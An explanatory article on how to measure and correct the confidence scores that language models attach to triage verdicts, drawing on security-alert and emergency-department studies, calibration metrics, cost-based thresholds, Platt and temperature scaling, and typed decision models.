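# Calibrated confidence for AI verdicts in high-volume triage

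## Verdicts, confidence scores and what calibration means

Triage is the sorting of incoming cases by whether, and how soon, someone must act on them. Emergency departments triage patients and security teams triage alerts, and both tend to have more cases than staff. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do part of the sorting. A model reads a case and returns a verdict, such as "benign", "malicious" or a priority level, often with a confidence score, which is meant to be the probability that the verdict is right. If a team could trust these scores, it could decide in advance which verdicts to act on without review and which to check. That trust depends on calibration, which is how closely the scores match outcomes. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts with a score of 90% should turn out right.

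### Two queues

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Sensors raise alerts, and an analyst either closes each one or escalates it for investigation. Staff time limits how many alerts the team can review. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, by Khanna, Nandan and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike (2026), estimates that an analyst takes about an hour to review each detection. One week of the paper's data, from one large SOC, contains 42,686 detections. At an hour each, reviewing them all would take more than a thousand people a full working week.

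Auto-closing means dismissing an alert on the AI verdict alone. Under the instructions for the triage agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, which "may receive no further human review", while a "true positive" verdict sends it to an analyst. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested auto-closing in a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The language model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and returned a verdict and a confidence score. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert. This removed 90% of the false positives the model received, but also 31–44% of the attacks, which other software had already detected and put in the queue.

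In US emergency departments, a nurse usually sorts patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, for patients who need lifesaving treatment at once, to level 5, the least urgent. The nurse asks in turn whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention, whether the presentation is high-risk, how many resources the case will take, and whether the vital signs are dangerous. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US departments use the index, and studies of its application found 59% accuracy. An analyst can close an alert, but a triage nurse only decides how soon each patient is seen, so the errors are in the order of patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* describes the two kinds: overtriage, which misallocates scarce resources, and undertriage, which endangers patients who cannot wait.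 Researchers have also started testing language models on this task. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 16,107 walk-in patients at a German hospital.

### What the score refers to

If an alert has probability p of being malicious, a "malicious" verdict has probability p of being right and a "benign" verdict has probability 1 − p. A "benign" verdict at 97% confidence therefore means a 3% chance that the alert is malicious. An analyst who sorts the queue by confidence will find that alert next to a "malicious" one at 97%, and a column headed "confidence" doesn't explain the difference.

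Severity is how bad things would be if the alert were real, which is separate from confidence that it is real. A 3% chance that someone is copying the customer database may need attention sooner than a near-certain case of nuisance adware. Khanna and colleagues keep severity and confidence apart. Their model takes the sensor's severity rating as one of its inputs, and the system outputs a label with the probability that the label is correct. Commercial tools separate the two less clearly. Microsoft's *Understand security alerts*, the documentation for its Defender for Cloud product, bases an alert's "severity" on confidence in the finding and confidence that someone meant harm. By that definition, the possible database theft ranks low because confidence in it is still low.

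"Confidence" has several meanings. Tenzir's *Detection Finding*, which reproduces the alert format of the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, an industry standard, has separate fields for severity, confidence, priority, impact and verdict. Its confidence field describes the accuracy of the rule that raised the alert, not the accuracy of the verdict on that alert. AWS's *FindingProviderFields* defines confidence as the likelihood that a finding correctly identifies the behaviour it was meant to identify. On that scale, a finding from a rule that detects logins from a new country can score 100 even when the login belongs to an employee on holiday. Calibration cannot correct the mistake of using these confidence values in an auto-close rule as if they were probabilities of malice.

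With more than two possible verdicts, a single score also omits how the remaining probability is divided among the other verdicts. Suppose a model gives a patient a 5% chance of being ESI level 1, 40% of level 2, 45% of level 3, 8% of level 4 and 2% of level 5. The verdict is level 3, at 45% confidence, but the chance that the patient is *more* urgent than that (level 1 or 2) is also 45%. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is correct and "uncertainty" for the spread of belief over all the possible answers.

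The wording of the question also affects measured calibration. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small decision models on triage notes with a yes-or-no question about urgency, where "yes" was right only for ESI level 1. Every model with 3 billion parameters or more returned "yes" for all the level-1 patients, but also for 72–100% of the patients at levels 2 and 3. Rewriting the question to specify immediate resuscitation, as opposed to urgent or non-urgent care, eliminated the wrong "yes" answers on the urgent patients. With the same models and notes, accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points and calibration error fell by a factor of three to four. Much of what looked like bad calibration came from the models applying "urgent" more broadly than the answer key did.

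### Measuring calibration

Suppose a system scores each of 1,000 alerts as 90% likely to be benign, and analysts later establish that 800 of them were. The system is overconfident by ten percentage points, but in triage the attacks matter most, and there are 200 of them where the scores implied 100. A much smaller gap can have the same effect. If alerts scored at 99% are benign only 98% of the time, there are again twice as many attacks as the scores implied.

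A reliability diagram shows such gaps. It groups verdicts into bins of similar scores and plots each bin's share of correct verdicts against its average score. For a perfectly calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal. The 1,000 alerts above make a point at (0.9, 0.8), which is below the diagonal and indicates overconfidence. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one figure. For each bin, take the gap between average score and share right, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it:

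ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share right − average score|

ECE is convenient but easy to misread. Suppose the system also scores another 1,000 alerts at 80% benign, and 900 of them are benign. Both bins are off by ten points, so the ECE is 0.10. If a single bin covers both groups, the average score is 85% and 1,700 of the 2,000 verdicts are right, which is also 85%, so the ECE is zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. A large, well-calibrated group can also hide a problem. Suppose we add 8,000 alerts scored at 99% benign to the original 1,000, and 99% of the added alerts are benign. The ECE is then about 0.011, even though the 90% group still contains twice as many attacks as its score implies.

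The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For the 1,000 alerts at 90%, the 800 right verdicts contribute 0.01 each and the 200 wrong ones 0.81 each, for an average of 0.17. If the system had given them all 80%, which was its actual accuracy, the average would have been 0.16, the lowest that any single confidence score could achieve on that group. The Brier score is therefore called a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probability does better on average than any other answer. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.17 in this example. The other 0.16 is there because the system gave 800 harmless alerts and 200 attacks the same confidence score.

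Telling those cases apart is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case has a higher score for malice than a randomly chosen benign one. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same name for a slightly different quantity, the probability that a *correct verdict* gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, so it is worth checking which of the two a paper reports.

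AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but a clinician following the model would then advise even a woman at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

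A system can also be well calibrated but useless for sorting alerts. If 2% of the alerts in a stream are malicious, a system that returns "benign, 98%" for every alert is right 98% of the time, with an ECE of zero and a low Brier score of 0.0196. But it ranks no alert above any other, so its AUROC is 0.5. Good calibration alone is therefore not a reason to choose a system. A triage team needs one that separates malicious alerts from benign ones and gives each resulting group a confidence score that matches how often its verdicts are right.

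An accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the calibration of neural networks was getting worse even as their classification errors fell. Buyers also can't look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none reported it. A team has to measure calibration on its own cases, against its own labels, which also contain errors. Benning and colleagues, for example, used the nurse's ESI level as the reference. Given the 59% accuracy in the handbook, a calibrated score on such data is the probability of agreeing with a nurse rather than of being correct.

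### From a probability to a decision

SOC analysts tend to state their tolerance for error as precision. The precision of "benign" verdicts is the share of them that are correct, and recall is the share of all benign alerts that get the verdict. Clinicians testing for a disease call these quantities positive predictive value and sensitivity. The analysts who worked with Khanna and colleagues were comfortable auto-closing alerts at 98% benign precision and moving alerts to the front of the queue at 99% malicious precision. Recall at those levels measures how much work the system saves them.

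Where 98% ought to come from is a question about costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, an analyst's time on a harmless alert, and M the cost of a miss. If the probability of malice is p, escalating costs (1 − p) × F on average, because the effort goes to waste only when the alert is harmless. Closing costs p × M. Escalation is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when p × M ≥ (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

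p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%. The system should close an alert only when the probability that it is benign is above 98%. Van Calster and colleagues use the same reasoning to work back from a threshold to the trade-off it implies. Surgeons who use ADNEX with a 10% threshold are accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer they treat properly. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. That range reflects disagreement about how harmful each error is, which can't be resolved by any statistic computed from the model.

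The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the cost ratio implied by a cutoff that someone picked because it sounded strict. Canale's pipeline closed alerts at 0.7 confidence in "benign". If the scores were calibrated, that cutoff would be right for an organisation to which a missed attack costs 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. Few would accept that ratio if they saw it written down. A stricter variant in the same study required 0.9, which corresponds to a ratio of nine.

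Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated what the choice does. They used two conventional classifiers rather than a language model, on a public set of network traffic, and set a miss at ten false alarms, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%. These are the results for the simpler classifier, a logistic regression:

| Escalate when P(malicious) is at least | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
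|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| 9.1%, after recalibrating the scores | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

The last row combines recalibration with a lower threshold, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The policy also included a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, but the 9.1% threshold already escalates those alerts, so the rule has no effect. No analysts took part. Still, the change is in the direction the formula predicts. At the 9.1% threshold there are about 7,400 more false alarms than at 50%, which is acceptable only while someone has time to review them. The formula treats F as fixed, but F changes when the queue is full.

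It also assumes that p is accurate, so poor calibration can lead to the wrong decision. If a miss costs 6 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold is 14.3%. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts scored 90% benign, the expected cost of closing the whole group is 600, for 100 missed attacks, and the expected cost of escalating it is 900, for 900 harmless alerts, so the system closes it. But if the group actually holds 200 attacks, closing it costs 1,200, while escalating it would have cost 800. If a miss cost 50 times as much as a false alarm, the same miscalibration would have done no harm, because 10% and 20% are both far above the 2% threshold and the alerts would have gone to an analyst either way. Calibration error matters most near the threshold, and an average over all scores, such as the ECE, may be a poor measure of it.

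A low threshold therefore requires a very accurate score. At 2%, the system must reliably distinguish an alert that is 99% likely to be benign from one that is 97% likely, and checking that it does takes many labelled cases. Among 200 alerts with a true malice rate of 2%, the expected number of attacks is four, but chance alone will produce eight or more about one time in twenty.

The 98% precision that the CrowdStrike analysts accepted is a looser standard than this 2% threshold, because precision is an average over everything the system closes, whereas the threshold applies to each alert. Suppose a system closes 900 alerts with a 1% chance of malice and 100 with an 11% chance. It will let through about 20 attacks, which is 98% precision. At a cost ratio of 50, closing the last 100 alerts has an expected loss of 550, compared with 89 for escalating them.

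In the emergency department, the same logic applies to five levels instead of two actions, and the best assignment is the level with the lowest expected loss. If each level of undertriage carries a penalty of five and each level of overtriage a penalty of one, then for the patient with a 45% chance of level 3 and a 40% chance of level 2, assigning level 3 has an expected loss of 2.62 and assigning level 2 has an expected loss of 0.92. Level 2 is therefore the best assignment, even though level 3 is more likely. A system that returns only its top verdict and a confidence of 45% leaves out the numbers needed to work this out.

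The formula needs a reliable probability, and researchers disagree about how to get one, or whether to try. Some think the model's own score already contains most of the information and only needs correcting against past outcomes. Others think a second model, trained to judge whether the first one's verdicts are right, will give a better number. Others would have the system decide only as many cases as it can while keeping its errors under a guaranteed limit, and pass the rest to people. And some would not use a score to close any case, and would require specific evidence for a verdict before it takes effect.

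## The case for correcting the model's own confidence

The cheapest way to get a reliable probability is to keep the score the model already gives and correct it against past outcomes. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to one group of verdicts, of which 80% are right, and 85% to another group, of which 65% are right. It is badly overconfident, but its scores still separate the safer verdicts from the riskier ones. A few hundred past cases with known outcomes are enough to estimate how accurate verdicts are at each score. The correction needs no access to the model's internals and adds almost nothing to the running cost, and a reliability diagram on fresh cases shows whether it worked.

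This view depends on models scoring their right verdicts higher than their wrong ones, which they often do. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open model, sort bank customers' messages into 77 types of request. It was right on 77% of all messages, and on 94.5% of the half with its highest scores.

The labelled cases also have to cover the whole range of scores. A security team that investigates only the alerts it escalates never learns the outcomes of the ones it closed, so it has to send analysts a random sample of the closed alerts too.

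### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the verdict is a single token, its probability can serve as the confidence score. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "benign", 0.20 to "malicious" and 0.20 to everything else. Leaving out everything else and rescaling the other two to sum to 1 gives 0.75 for "benign" and 0.25 for "malicious". Deußer and colleagues obtained Qwen's scores this way and discarded very little probability, because the model typically put 99.7% of it on the permitted answers.

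Token probabilities depend partly on the names and order of the options. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes software that estimates and removes this bias before making any other correction. Some companies also don't disclose the probabilities. Anthropic reports none, according to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a comparison on political science tasks.

Any chat model can state its confidence when asked for a number along with the verdict. Another option is to run the same case several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the verdicts agree. If nine runs out of ten return "benign", the score is 0.9. When the answers are free text, the software first groups those that mean the same thing, and semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one, and checking for agreement can't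 reveal an error that the model makes every time.

Token probabilities ought to be the best calibrated of the three because of how models are pre-trained. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the model gives the true probabilities. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. But rewarding good answers does not favor a probability of 70% over 99% for an answer that is right 70% of the time. *JEV versus LLMs* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's ECE on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

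*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three families of open models on trivia questions. The post-trained version was worse calibrated in every family. One family, Olmo2, has public checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.163 after training on example conversations to 0.196 after training on preferences and 0.212 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues do not establish why calibration worsened.

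They also tried having the base model score the post-trained model's answers. The base model reads the question and the answer, and the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens becomes the confidence score. This table shows the ECE on the trivia questions for each source of scores. The last row is for temperature scaling, a correction fitted to labelled answers:

| Source of the score | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo2-7B |
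|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.341 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.177 | 0.289 | 0.205 |
| Agreement among samples (semantic entropy) | 0.244 | 0.358 | 0.191 |
| Base model's token probabilities | 0.031 | 0.112 | 0.027 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.029 |

None of the three usual sources of confidence is best for all the models, and all are poor. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, cuts the error of the token probabilities by a factor of about four to eight. Tan and colleagues found further evidence that the information needed for calibration survives post-training. They trained a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to the base model's, without using any correct answers, and it recovered most of the base model's calibration.

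These are small models answering trivia questions. Larger models start out better calibrated, but the ECE of Qwen2.5's token probabilities only falls from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion, which is still far too high to act on. Using the base model's probabilities doesn't fully fix the problem either. On a harder set of questions, its scores for Llama's answers had an ECE of 0.246. This method also requires access to the base model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have. Anyone can instead correct the score against labelled cases.

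### Turning a score into a probability

Two of the standard corrections work on log-odds. The odds of a score p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A stated confidence of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. Log-odds are zero at a confidence of 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit, so a formula can stretch or shift them without producing a probability above 1.

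Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds / T))

A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.47, which lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.81. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and a score of 0.50 stays the same. Temperatures above 1 pull scores towards 0.50, which suits an overconfident model, and temperatures below 1 push them away from it. To choose the temperature, T, a program searches for the value that makes the outcomes in the labelled sample most probable. If there are more than two possible verdicts, the program divides the model's raw score for each one by T before converting the scores to probabilities.

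Because 50% always stays at 50%, temperature scaling can't help a model that leans towards one verdict. If alerts with a 50% score for malice turn out to be malicious only a fifth of the time, the correction needs a shift as well as a stretch. Platt scaling has both:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A × log-odds + B)))

Temperature scaling is the special case where A is 1/T and B is zero. With A = 0.5 and B = −0.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.38. A few hundred cases are usually enough to fit A and B. But the formula allows only one family of curves, so if the true relation between scores and outcomes has a different shape, some corrected scores will be wrong.

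Isotonic regression assumes no formula and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. For example, if four groups of 100 alerts have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for "benign", and 55, 72, 68 and 90 alerts turn out to be benign, the two middle groups are in the wrong order. The method pools them and gives both a probability of 0.70, while the outer groups get 0.55 and 0.90. This flexibility requires more data, especially at the top of the scale, where alerts are closed automatically. If the 30 highest-scoring alerts in the sample all turn out to be benign, isotonic regression will give 100% to every later alert in that range. But even if almost 10% of such alerts were malicious, a sample of 30 would contain no attacks about one time in twenty.

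Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with A above zero) are strictly increasing, so they keep alerts in the same order and don't change AUROC. Isotonic regression can create ties between neighbouring scores but never reverses their order. None of these methods can therefore separate right verdicts from wrong ones when the model gives both the same range of scores. At best, they give every verdict a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy.

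Fitting a separate correction for each type of alert is a partial exception, because it can change the order between types. If a model is overconfident about phishing but not about malware, separate corrections will move the doubtful phishing verdicts down the combined queue.

Since a single correction preserves the order of the scores, a threshold on the corrected scores selects the same alerts as some other threshold on the raw ones. A team can use the correction to find that raw threshold, which may be too high for the model to reach. The CrowdStrike analysts in the previous section wanted 98% precision before closing alerts automatically. If a team makes 98% the minimum for each alert, the corrected odds must be at least 49 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the raw odds must be at least the square of that, 2,401 to 1, or a raw score of about 0.9996. If the model's scores are whole percentages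 no higher than 99%, the system can't close any alerts automatically.

A correction can also work less well on cases unlike those it was fitted on. When Tan and colleagues fitted temperatures for Llama on one set of questions and applied them to others, the ECE was on average 0.089 higher than on the original set. They attributed this to differences in accuracy between the sets. If a temperature is fitted on questions the model usually gets right, the model's confidence will stay too high on questions it often gets wrong.

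### Platt scaling in lung cancer triage

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) applied Platt scaling to language models' stated confidence in a medical triage task. CT screening finds many lung nodules, most of them harmless, and someone has to decide which ones need a specialist. The study used 955 nodules from a public collection. Radiologists had rated features such as margin and texture, and a fixed template turned each nodule's ratings, size and position into a sentence. A language model read the sentence, without seeing the scan, and gave a confidence score. The best of the five models tested, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, had an AUROC of 0.907 with no training on the task.

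The system converts the stated confidence to log-odds and applies Platt scaling, with A and B fitted on nodules from other patients. If the corrected probability of cancer is at least 78% or at most 22%, the language model's verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to Certain-Net, a neural network trained on the images. The table compares raw and corrected scores under the same rule. F1 combines precision and recall into a single figure, with 1 as the best possible:

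| Score | ECE | Brier score | Decided by the language model | F1 of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stated confidence | 0.0845 | 0.1239 | 65.5% | 0.878 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.0421 | 0.1230 | 76.5% | 0.882 |

The ECE halved, but the Brier score hardly changed. Most of the Brier score came from cancers and harmless nodules that had received similar scores, and Platt scaling can't separate those. The practical gain was a smaller workload, as the share of cases going to Certain-Net fell from 34.5% to 23.5%.

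That fall is surprising at first, because Islam and colleagues describe the raw scores as overconfident, and simply pulling them towards 50% would have sent more cases to Certain-Net. Platt scaling must have shifted the scores towards one verdict or moved some of them away from 50%. It keeps the scores in the same order, so its contribution was to find better cut-offs, which could have been applied to the raw scores instead.

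The combined system was right on 86.9% of the nodules, compared with 83.0% for Gemini alone and 85.1% for Certain-Net alone. The gain over Certain-Net was about 17 nodules. Certain-Net still had a higher AUROC than the combined system (0.933 against 0.920). The better argument for the system is that it matches the specialist model while using it for less than a quarter of the cases.

Islam and colleagues also offer a proof that calibration improves these referrals. They compare their system with an ideal one that knows each nodule's true probability of cancer and refers cases by the same rule:

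extra errors ≤ 2Δ + π

Here Δ is the average distance between the system's probability and the true one, and π is the share of cases where the two systems disagree about whether to refer. They then treat a low ECE as evidence of a low Δ, but this inference is weak. A system that gives every nodule the overall cancer rate has an ECE of zero, like the system that returns "benign, 98%" for every alert, but its Δ is large. So the theorem supports getting each case's probability right, which none of these corrections can guarantee.

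A second result puts an upper limit on the system's error rate by adding a margin for bad luck to the error rate in a test sample. The margin depends only on sample size. With 191 nodules in each test group, it is 8.9 percentage points, and in the worst group an error rate of 16.8% became a limit of 25.6%. Shrinking the margin to one point would take about 15,000 labelled nodules. The limit assumes that the threshold was fixed in advance, but Islam and colleagues chose theirs using the pooled test predictions.

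The test was easier than real screening in several ways. The labels are radiologists' opinions, unconfirmed by biopsy. The study left out nodules with a middling rating, which a triage system would find hardest. More than half of the remaining nodules counted as malignant, unlike in a screening programme. And a radiologist had already examined and described every nodule before the language model received it, so the system doesn't replace that first reading.

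### Models built to return probabilities

Some developers want to build calibration into the model. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first commercial typed decision model. The user supplies a case and a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option instead of text. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes three types of question. A "Choice" picks from named options, a "Score" places the case on a scale, and a "Noul" (short for Bernoulli) gives the probability that a statement is true. A security team could use one request to ask what kind of attack an alert suggests, how severe it would be and whether it is real.

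In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the aim is for answers with a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time. TypeSafe has not published the details of the method or the model's architecture. Almeida also writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". This is true in the sense that Jev can't return an option that isn't on the list, but it can still choose the wrong one.

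At the University of Bonn, Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for less than $10. They sent the same requests to two open models and read their token probabilities. Jev's probabilities were well calibrated on Choice questions, with an ECE of 0.028 over 279,925 answers, compared with 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.208 for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. But three large datasets dominate those figures. When every dataset counts equally and single yes/no questions are included, Jev's ECE is 0.074 and Qwen's is 0.075.

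Jev's calibration was worst where its accuracy was lowest. On a set of short messages labelled by emotion, it was right 58.5% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.279. A team therefore can't assume that confidence will be low on the types of case where accuracy is low.

The yes/no probabilities needed more correction. One dataset tests the detection of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack an AI system that reads it. Jev's AUROC was 0.982, so it ranked nearly all the injections above nearly all the harmless texts. But at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 30 of the 60 injections, with no false alarms. Most of the other 30 still scored higher than the harmless texts, so a lower threshold would catch many of them with few false alarms. With only 116 texts in the dataset, though, it is hard to tell exactly where to set it.

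When one request contained many yes/no questions about rare categories, Jev erred in the other direction. Its average probability of "yes" was 20.9%, while the true share was 4.1%. For some datasets, Deußer and colleagues chose new thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples and tested them on other examples. The new thresholds raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 for finding unfair clauses in terms of service, and from 0.72 to 0.83 for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. For recognising legally void clauses in German consumer contracts, F1 stayed at 0.20. Jev's AUROC there was only 0.784, so no threshold could separate the void clauses well.

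Public benchmarks mostly consist of questions with one clear answer, and Jev does worse when a case is truly uncertain. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) compares its probabilities with known true ones. The Choice answers, which did so well in Bonn, were further from the true probabilities than the yes/no and Score answers. Choice tended to give a very high probability to any option whose true probability was 50% or more.

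In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found something similar with artificial support tickets. They removed a line from each ticket so that two priority levels fitted equally well, but Jev still put an average of 89% of its probability on one of them. A triage queue contains many alerts with too little evidence to settle the matter, and it is most important for a confidence score to flag these.

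On tickets and emails with clear answers, Sharma and colleagues found the opposite fault. Jev was underconfident on all six of their main questions, although its scores ranked its own errors at least as well as any other model's. Underconfidence can make a threshold useless when the threshold is based on how bad each kind of error is. Their phishing test treated a missed attack as being as bad as 20 false alarms, so the system should flag any email with a probability of phishing above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave almost all the legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails. Temperature scaling can repair this kind of error. A legitimate email with a score of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 1 to 81, which lowers the email's score to 1.2%, below the threshold.

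But the correction has to match the question. In Bonn, Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 Choice datasets, so a temperature fitted to those tests would have made the phishing scores worse. Sharma and colleagues conclude that each model, question type and question needs its own correction. When they reworded the same rule for ticket priority, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points, so a team that edits its prompt should fit the correction again.

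In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) audited the 28 papers on these models that appeared in the first nine days after Jev's release. They found that Jev's raw calibration was inconsistent from task to task. One study used Jev to look for particular details in road accident reports. Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of the answers should be "yes", but human readers put the figure at 2.7%. Correcting the scores using separate labelled data cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

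Jev's scores don't distinguish an alert with a 1% chance of being an attack from one with a 0.1% chance, which matters for anyone who needs a very strict threshold. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. With a limit of just under 2% for the chance of malice, as in the previous section, only a score of 0.01 is low enough to close an alert.

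The audit also found no sign that the typed format itself makes a model more accurate. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 never compared it with the token probabilities of an ordinary language model. Five papers made this comparison, and none showed a clear advantage for the typed format. For example, in a study of scam calls, a typed model and an ordinary one with the same underlying network had AUROCs of 0.972 and 0.950, and both had an ECE of 0.050 after temperature scaling.

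Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, read an unmodified Qwen model's token probabilities for each option. The model, which has 4 billion parameters, correctly answered 81.4% of the 231 public questions in JevBench, a test for typed decision models, with an ECE of 0.057. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.278. A team that already runs a capable open model may therefore have usable scores, provided it reads them before the model writes out any reasoning, because that reasoning can weaken the signal.

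These results suggest that a correction on local data can make a model's scores usable, whether or not the vendor describes them as calibrated. The correction is weakest on confident errors. These have the same high scores as correct verdicts, so no correction that preserves the order of the scores can move them below the threshold without moving the correct verdicts too. Many systems pass low-confidence cases to a stronger model, but that model would rarely receive these errors, and it helps only if it makes different mistakes. In one study in the audit, Jev graded texts against a set of criteria, and the researchers showed its most confident errors to other language models. Those models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts.

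## The case for training a second model to judge the verdict

A correction of that kind works only if right and wrong verdicts tend to get different scores, and written reasoning can erase the difference. Many triage systems have the model reason through a case before it gives a verdict, which often makes the verdict more accurate and gives the analyst something to check. But the model has then already written its conclusion before it reaches the label. After "based on this evidence, the detection is malicious", the next label is almost certain to be "malicious". The probability of that token reflects how well the label follows from the reasoning, so it can be high even when the reasoning is bad. Researchers who want to keep the reasoning therefore look for confidence elsewhere, mainly from a second model, or judge, trained on past cases to recognize when the first model is likely to be wrong.

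Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how step-by-step reasoning affects the confidence of seven models. Each model answered the MMLU exam twice, once with a letter alone and once after reasoning. All seven were more confident after reasoning, and their confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1-8B rose from 0.11 to 0.28. GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, but reasoning had also made its answers more accurate. On questions where a model chose the same answer both times, the ECE rose for all seven.

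A model can assign an extreme probability to an answer even when it more often gives a different one. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), a small Qwen model answered hard science questions 64 times each. When its answer differed from the one it gave most often to that question, it still typically put odds of at least 780 million to one on its chosen letter over the nearest alternative. Across questions, the odds helped only a little to separate right answers from wrong ones, since 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones had odds above about 22,000 to one. Rejecting answers below that threshold would remove only about a quarter of the errors.

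Reasoning doesn't make every kind of score worse. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models' confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, which the researchers attribute to how these models explore alternatives and backtrack. It is therefore worth testing a model's stated confidence before training a judge.

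### What a judge learns from past answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that models had no advantage in judging their own answers. They trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would get it right. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also read the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it had more subject knowledge.

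Xiao and colleagues then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. The judge reads a question and a response, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the response is correct. Asking for this probability without any training gave an ECE of 0.219 and an AUROC of 0.807 on Llama3.1-8B's answers, while the trained judge had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.890. It did about as well on two models whose answers were not in its training data.

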